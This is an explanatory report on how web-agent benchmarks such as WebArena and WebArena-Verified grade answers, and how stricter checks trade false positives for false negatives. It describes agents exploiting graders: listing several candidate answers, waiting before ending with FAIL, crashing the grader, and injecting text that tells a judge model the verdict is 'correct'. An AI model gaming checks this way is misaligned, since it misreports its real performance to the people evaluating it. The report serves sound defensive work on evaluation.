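Training also makes a check's measured error rates outdated. As the model learns the accepted wording, the check rejects fewer of its right answers. If the model comes to use a loophole in the check, the check accepts more of its wrong ones. Both changes raise the reward even if the model finds no more correct answers. A developer who audited the check before training would have to audit it again on the trained model's answers.

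### How much of the gain is phrasing?

*ZeroSearch* contains an unintended test of this. One of its baselines, R1, receives the same kind of training but can't search, so it has to answer from facts already stored in the model. The table shows exact-match scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. PopQA is a set of factual questions not used in training.

| Method | Can it search? | Trained with token F1? | PopQA | Average of seven sets |
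|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | no | no | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompted to reason first | no | no | 3.8% | 17.4% |
| R1 | no | yes | 24.2% | 25.7% |
| *ZeroSearch* | yes | yes | 48.8% | 39.1% |

On PopQA, training raised the score from 3.8% to 24.2% without any access to documents. The model can hardly have learned that many PopQA facts from questions in other datasets. It may have learned to recall facts better, or to answer where it used to decline. But much of the increase could also come from giving a bare name where the untrained model wrote a sentence that exact match rejected. Averaged over the seven datasets, R1 gained 8.3 points over the model prompted to reason, more than a third of *ZeroSearch*'s 21.7-point gain.

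The other models' scores rose in the same way. Sun and colleagues trained six versions of R1 from three models, a larger and a smaller Qwen and a small Llama, and these versions scored between 19.4% and 30.0% on PopQA. The same three models scored between 1.2% and 7.4% when they were only prompted and could not search.

Sun and colleagues' training curves also suggest that output format matters early in training. The instruction-tuned models began with higher rewards than the base models, which had only learned to continue text. They attribute this to better instruction following. The base models later reached comparable rewards. In a study of one base model, the number of searches first dropped sharply while the reward rose slowly, as the model learned the correct format and stopped making redundant calls. The reward climbed steeply only after that.

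Regrading the untrained model's answers by hand would show which explanation is right. If many of the 96% that failed on PopQA contain the right name inside a sentence, training mostly taught the model how to phrase answers it could already give. If they are wrong or evasive, the gain reflects a real improvement in answering the questions.

There is even less evidence for agents that operate websites. No published experiment seems to have trained the same web agent under WebArena's substring check and under a stricter one, then compared how often each version listed several candidate answers. People would need to grade a sample of answers at several points during training, because the reward alone doesn't show whether an agent is finding more answers or just listing more candidates. Longer final answers would be a useful early warning, as long as developers measure their length separately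 from the reasoning.

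## Stricter checks and what they cost

Passing "41, 42 or 43" is a false positive and failing "63 min" is a false negative, and fixing one kind of error can cause the other. When a developer replaces a check with a stricter one that passes only some of the same answers, the only verdicts that change are on the answers that used to pass and now fail. If *w* of these answers are wrong and *r* are right, the new check makes *w* − *r* fewer mistakes. Suppose a new rule fails 40 answers that used to pass, and people who read them find that 30 are wrong. The rule has removed 30 false positives and added 10 false negatives. People only have to regrade those 40 answers to learn this.

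### Patching a substring check

The table applies four repaired checks to a question about how many orders a page lists, where the reference answer is 42. The middle three columns each include whole-word matching, and the last column requires the whole answer to be a single number.

| Final answer | Right? | Plain substring | Whole words | At most 100 characters | Only one number | Number field |
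|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 42 orders, of which 3 were returned | yes | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 142 | no | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| every integer from 0 to 999 | no | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 41, 42 or 43 | no | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| It is not 42 | no | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Whole-word matching fails "142", but it also fails "4/5" for a four-star rating and does nothing about lists.

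A length cap stops an agent from submitting a whole database, though short lists still fit. A cap of 100 characters would fail an honest answer to a question that asks for 40 customer names, so the author has to set the cap for each task.

Limiting the number of candidates in a response directly restricts answer listing. If the limit is *m*, an agent can still list its *m* most likely candidates and pass if any of them is correct, so only a limit of one removes the incentive to list. The program also has to recognize candidates. This is easy for numbers, but a limit of one then rejects a correct answer such as "42 orders, of which 3 were returned". Names are much harder, because a program can't easily tell a second candidate from a person mentioned in passing.

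*VisualWebArena* added a function called `must_exclude`, which gives 0 if any string from a stored set appears in the answer and 1 otherwise. In its example, the answer "$1.99, $2.50, $10.00" passes because it contains neither "1.50" nor "2.00". If the function uses a plain substring search, it would wrongly reject a correct price of $21.50 because it contains "1.50".

This rule works best when the task author knows all the wrong answers in advance. If the question is which of the Books, Movies and Music forums has the most posts, the author can require "Books" and forbid the other two. An agent that lists all three or repeats the question then fails. But an agent that writes "Books, with 57 posts against 42 in Movies" also fails, even though that is a better answer than the bare name. The rule is safer on web pages than on free text. *VisualWebArena* can apply its text functions to the contents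 of a page, so a test could check that a product's name no longer appears on a wish list. The shop's software generates that page and won't add comments that mention a removed product.

Of these patches, only the number field catches "It is not 42", because it does not accept sentences.

### WebArena-Verified

ServiceNow's WebArena-Verified is the most thorough attempt to replace WebArena's string checks. Amine El Hattami and three colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025. According to ServiceNow's abstract, the team audited all 812 tasks, repaired evaluations that didn't fit their tasks and clarified ambiguous instructions. They also replaced substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of value, and removed the language-model judge.

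An agent no longer ends a task with free text. It submits a JSON object, a standard text format made of named fields. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the guide to the release, describes four of them:

- `task_type` names the operation: retrieving data, changing something or navigating to a page.
- `status` is either success or a specific error code.
- `retrieved_data` holds the answer as a list, and is null when the task asks for no data.
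- `error_details` explains a failure.

The guide works through task 108, which asks for the monthly count of successful orders from January to May 2023. The sample agent returns five items, each with a month and a count: Jan 12, Feb 7, March 5, April 9 and May 5. The evaluator converts the months to "january", "february" and so on, and the counts to numbers such as 12.0. The converted answer matches the stored values, so the evaluator gives it a score of 1.

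The table compares the typed check with a hypothetical `must_include` rule that requires the five counts as the strings "12", "7", "5", "9" and "5". It shows the results of both checks on the sample answer and some hypothetical variants. For the variants, the typed results assume that the evaluator requires the stated fields and exactly the expected items.

| Answer to task 108 | Right? | Five required strings | Typed comparison |
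|---|---|---|---|
| The sample answer, with mixed month names | yes | pass | pass |
| January and February counts swapped | no | pass | fail |
| May given as 8 instead of 5 | no | pass | fail |
| A count for every month of 2023 | no | pass | fail |
| The right counts in an ordinary sentence | yes | pass | fail |
| The right counts in a field called "orders" | yes | pass | fail |

The wrong count for May passes the string check because March's "5" satisfies both requirements for a 5. Typed comparison checks each month's count separately, so it catches this error and the swap. But it also rejects the last two answers, which a person would readily accept.

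The evaluator saves both the agent's raw values and the normalized ones, so a developer can see when normalization has merged two different answers or failed to merge two equivalent ones. It also records a checksum (a short fingerprint) of the grading code and the task data, which lets two laboratories confirm they used the same version. Checksums would have helped with WebArena's `fuzzy_match`, which different papers have run with different judges under the same name.

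### How much did the false negatives fall?

WebArena-Verified "reduces false negatives by approximately 11%" on the one baseline agent that its abstract mentions. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is a relative reduction or one in percentage points. If the starting rate were 46%, the share of successful runs that WebArena's rules failed in *AgentRewardBench*, a relative reduction of 11% would lower it to about 41%, and a reduction of 11 percentage points to 35%. For an agent that truly succeeds on half the tasks, the first would add about 2.5 points to the score and the second 5.5.

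The abstract gives no figure for false positives, but ServiceNow argues that the new format reduces them. It gives the example of an agent that has to retrieve some data but only opens the page that contains it. The original check tested only the final page, so the agent passed. The new check also requires the operation to be "retrieve", so an agent that reports having navigated fails. The example shows that the new format removes one kind of false positive, but not how common that kind was.

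The 11% also doesn't measure the effect of typed comparison alone, because the audit changed references, instructions and comparisons together. Some of WebArena's false negatives had little to do with strictness. *AgentOccam* (2024), a paper on a simple web agent, found that no answer could pass tasks 16 to 20, not even the reference answer. These tasks stored the reference as a list, such as "driving: 2min" and "walking: 16min", and the judge compared the agent's whole answer with each item separately. A full answer was therefore only "partially correct" against each item, which scores zero. *AgentOccam* fixed this by joining the items into one string, which removes false negatives without making the comparison stricter or looser.

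A fault like this can repeat in every task made from the same template. ServiceNow reports confidence intervals as well as averages over templates, which keep a template with many tasks from dominating the score.

Readers also have to check which version of WebArena-Verified Hard a score refers to, because scores on the two versions are not comparable. The abstract describes a subset of 137 tasks that cuts the cost of evaluation by 83%. The released version has 258 tasks, 68% fewer than the full set, according to ServiceNow's package page.

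### Why a stricter comparison can fail fewer right answers

If the agent's answers stay the same, making a rule stricter can only increase false negatives. ServiceNow reports fewer of them partly because the new instructions state the required format, which changes how the agent writes its answers.

Let *g*(*v*) be the share of right answers that agents write in form *v*, and *p*(*v*) the share of those that the check passes. The false-negative rate is

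*b* = Σ *g*(*v*) (1 − *p*(*v*))

A stricter check lowers *p* for many forms, while stating the required format moves *g* toward the form the check accepts. Suppose an old check accepts several common wordings that cover 80% of right answers, so *b* is 20%. A new check accepts only one format, but the instruction specifies that format and 95% of right answers use it. *b* is then 5%, even though the new check would have failed most of the old answers.

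Tasks 107 and 108, for example, are made from the same template. Task 107 asks for order counts from May to December 2022, and ServiceNow added a sentence to the instruction that tells the agent to return a list of objects with a "month" field and a "count" field. The agent doesn't have to guess whether the grader accepts a table, a sentence or "05:8".

WebArena-Verified is strict about the structure of an answer but more tolerant than plain equality about the values in it. For example, it accepts "Jan", "January" and "january" as the same month. Ignoring such spelling differences would be risky in arbitrary text, but it is safe in a field known to contain a month. The release also normalizes currencies, dates, web addresses and coordinates for the same reason.

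The gain depends on agents following the format and on the developers stating it consistently. Two of the fields are called `task_type` and `retrieved_data` in the guide, but `action` and `results` in ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks*. Unless the evaluator accepts both sets of names, an agent that browses perfectly could fail every task because its developer copied the second set.

### Answers too specific to guess

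A more detailed reference answer is harder to guess. ServiceNow added detail to the references for impossible tasks, where an agent in the original WebArena could earn credit by submitting "N/A" almost immediately. The agent now has to choose an error code: not found, action not allowed, permission denied, data validation or unknown. The evaluator requires an exact match and no longer accepts "N/A".

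ServiceNow estimates that a naive guess among *M* codes succeeds about 1/*M* of the time, or 20% for these five. That assumes the agent guesses at random, but an agent that always submits the most common code passes every task that uses it. If 24 of 36 impossible tasks concerned missing information, an agent that always answered "not found" would pass two-thirds of them. Test authors can lower this figure by using each code about equally often, though they may have trouble inventing enough tasks that are impossible for the rarer reasons.

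The codes also add false negatives because their meanings overlap. When an ordinary user tries to delete someone else's project, "permission denied" and "action not allowed" both describe the result, so an agent that understands the situation can still pick the wrong one. *VisualWebArena* requires the agent to give a reason for each of its 46 impossible tasks instead of choosing from fixed categories, and a language model judges whether that reason matches the stored one. This allows different wordings but reintroduces the judge's errors.

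Requiring a minimum number of actions doesn't solve the problem either. In OSWorld, an agent passes an infeasible task by ending with the action `FAIL`. Wang and colleagues describe a fix that counted `FAIL` only after several other actions. In the next exploit, the agent waited a few times before ending with `FAIL`, and passed 29 of the 369 tasks.

### Checking what the browser sent

For tasks that change a website or open a page, WebArena-Verified reads a log of the requests the browser sent. One advantage over inspecting the live site is that researchers can regrade an old run from its saved answer and log, so they can measure how a new rule would have changed earlier scores without running the agents again.

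Checking the log also creates a new kind of false negative. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents an agent called Baya that can create a forum post without sending the browser request the evaluator looks for, so the evaluator doesn't detect the post. For tasks that WebArena had graded by string matching or page content, the paper therefore kept the original kind of check but used WebArena-Verified's revised instructions and corrected reference answers. This is reasonable, but it means two papers can both use WebArena-Verified's tasks and grade them differently.

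Studies that use the same evaluator may still run different sets of tasks. *Web$hell* (2026), which tests a text interface to the web, used the deterministic evaluator on 789 of the 812 tasks and had to leave out the other 23 because a Wikipedia file was no longer available for download.

### BenchJack's rounds of attack and repair

Wang and colleagues alternated attacks by BenchJack with repairs by a second coding agent. They stopped when BenchJack found no working exploit or when fixing the remaining flaws would have required a redesign. Both roles used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

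On WebArena, the first patches stopped the browser from opening local files and stored the reference answers separately. They also fixed cases where an empty input passed by default. For the language-model judge, the patches limited the input to 2 KB, put the agent's answer between markers and required a line stating the final verdict. However, the program searches the judge's whole reply for the verdict, so it might pick up a false one if the judge quotes the agent's text.

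A list of integers still passed 52 tasks after these repairs, but within three rounds BenchJack's success rate on WebArena fell to zero.

The repeated attacks were essential. In a separate experiment on all ten benchmarks, a single round of patches reduced the success of the original exploits to nearly zero on almost every benchmark. When BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of the ten. A developer who tests a patch only against the original exploit will usually conclude that it works, even though new attacks may still succeed.

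A success rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no more flaws. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool depends on the ability of its coding agent, so a stronger agent might find flaws that this one missed. Using the same model to attack and defend adds another risk, since the model may miss the same flaw in both roles.

The rate of successful exploits also doesn't measure whether a grader accepts right answers. A grader that failed every answer would have a rate of zero. Some of the patches could plausibly cause false negatives. For instance, the repaired WebArena gives 0 when the grading program crashes, whatever the agent did. That is better than quietly dropping the task from the total, which would let an agent raise its score by crashing the grader, but evaluators still need to measure how often the grader crashes on honest runs. They should therefore report the share of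 known right answers that still pass alongside the exploit rate.

Raising a similarity threshold can also reject right answers along with wrong ones. In OSWorld, the coding agent changed a fuzzy match to give credit only for a similarity of at least 0.95. With a reference of "63 minutes", this check rejects the wrong answer "53 minutes" but also the right answer "63 min".

### Testing the grader before the agents

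Besides recommending exact matching for short answers, Wang and colleagues tell developers in their checklist to count failed and crashed tasks in the total, write explicit rules for commas, currency symbols and units, and add answers that should not match to the grader's automatic tests. Adding these tests takes an afternoon at most. For a reference answer of $4.41, a developer could write the tests in this table and run them after every change to the grader.

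| Test answer | Expected verdict | Fault that the test would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 4.41 | pass | a missing currency symbol counts as an error |
| $4.410 | pass | the program compares text instead of values |
| 441 | fail | normalization deletes the decimal point |
| -4.41 | fail | normalization deletes the minus sign |
| $14.41 | fail | the program matches part of a number |
| $4.40 $4.41 $4.42 | fail | the program accepts several candidates |
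| not $4.41 | fail | the program ignores the rest of the sentence |
| an empty answer | fail | a missing value passes by default |

The checklist concentrates on answers that should fail. A developer also needs to test answers that should pass, or each repair will tend to make the grader harsher. The correction rules in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* are a useful source of such tests. The reviewers changed a fail to a pass for four reasons: an equivalent format, harmless extra text, a different order where the task specified none, and a successful change to the site that the final string rule had missed. They did not pass answers that the agent had inferred without evidence from a page. Developers can keep each real answer that such an audit changes to a pass as a permanent test.

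### What a typed answer leaves out

ServiceNow defends its format by arguing that current language models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON. This is probably true of a single object at the end of a task. Still, the WebArena-Lite audit found that even a strong model can fail because of syntax. Reviewers attributed nine of the 102 failed runs in GPT 5.5's best setting mainly to invalid action formats. In one task, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It worked out about three hours and 24 minutes by its fourth step, but then wrote its final action in an invalid form several times, and the run ended in an execution error.

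Someone who wants to measure browsing can spare the agent from writing JSON. In a demonstration in ServiceNow's guide, a person does a task by hand, closes the browser, and picks the operation and the status from two numbered menus. A script then writes the JSON. An agent could fill in a similar form, with one box for each value. It would still have to decide what the answer is and which box it belongs in, but a missing bracket could no longer make it fail the task.

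A more serious limitation is that many useful answers have no type. One WebArena task asked for the main criticisms of a product and the sentences that expressed them. ServiceNow couldn't check this without a judge, so it changed the task to listing the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can grade the new version exactly. But the original required the agent to read reviews and decide which complaints were important, while the new one requires it to filter by stars and copy titles. The new task excludes a four-star review that describes a dangerous fault, even though that review would matter in the original. The change improves outcome validity but tests a different ability, so a high score on the new task is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on the original.

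*WebArena-Pro* (2026) grades each of its 300 tasks, 79 of which depend on audio or video, against a list of criteria and can give partial credit. For example, one criterion in a task on the office platform NextCloud is that the agent viewed a project's chat history. Such a list can cover work that has no single short answer, but the grader must make more judgments. If it judges each of five criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right on only 77% of runs. A criterion about which page the agent viewed also penalizes an agent that found the same information elsewhere, which is the problem that outcome checks were meant to solve.

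### A strict rule first, then a judge

For short factual answers, developers can combine a strict rule with a language-model judge. The rule passes whatever matches exactly, and the judge sees only the answers that the rule failed. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. The rule passes no wrong answers but fails 20% of right ones, while the judge passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If the judge is equally accurate on the answers it receives, the expected numbers of errors are:

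| Procedure | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Answers that people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule alone | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Rule, then judge | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Rule, then judge, then people check what the judge passed | 0 | 1.2 | 12.8 |

The combination makes far fewer errors than either part alone. In practice the gain will be smaller, because the answers a rule marks wrong include the hardest ones to judge. The last procedure looks best for a published benchmark, since people read about 13 answers in 100 and no answer passes on the judge's decision alone.

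Without that human step, adding a judge lets agents exploit the check in ways the strict rule had prevented. An agent that can't find the answer loses nothing by failing the rule and trying to persuade the judge. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the answer tells the judge that the rubric requires the verdict "correct". Developers can limit this by showing the judge only the value in the answer field, cut to a few dozen characters, without any explanation. That is enough for the judge to compare "63 min" with "63 minutes", but it leaves the agent little room for a list or an instruction.

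*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* recommends publishing the original and corrected scores side by side, with the rule behind each correction. Results from a combined grader could likewise show how many answers passed the strict rule and how many passed only on review. If most of an agent's lead over another agent comes from the second group, readers know to look at those answers.
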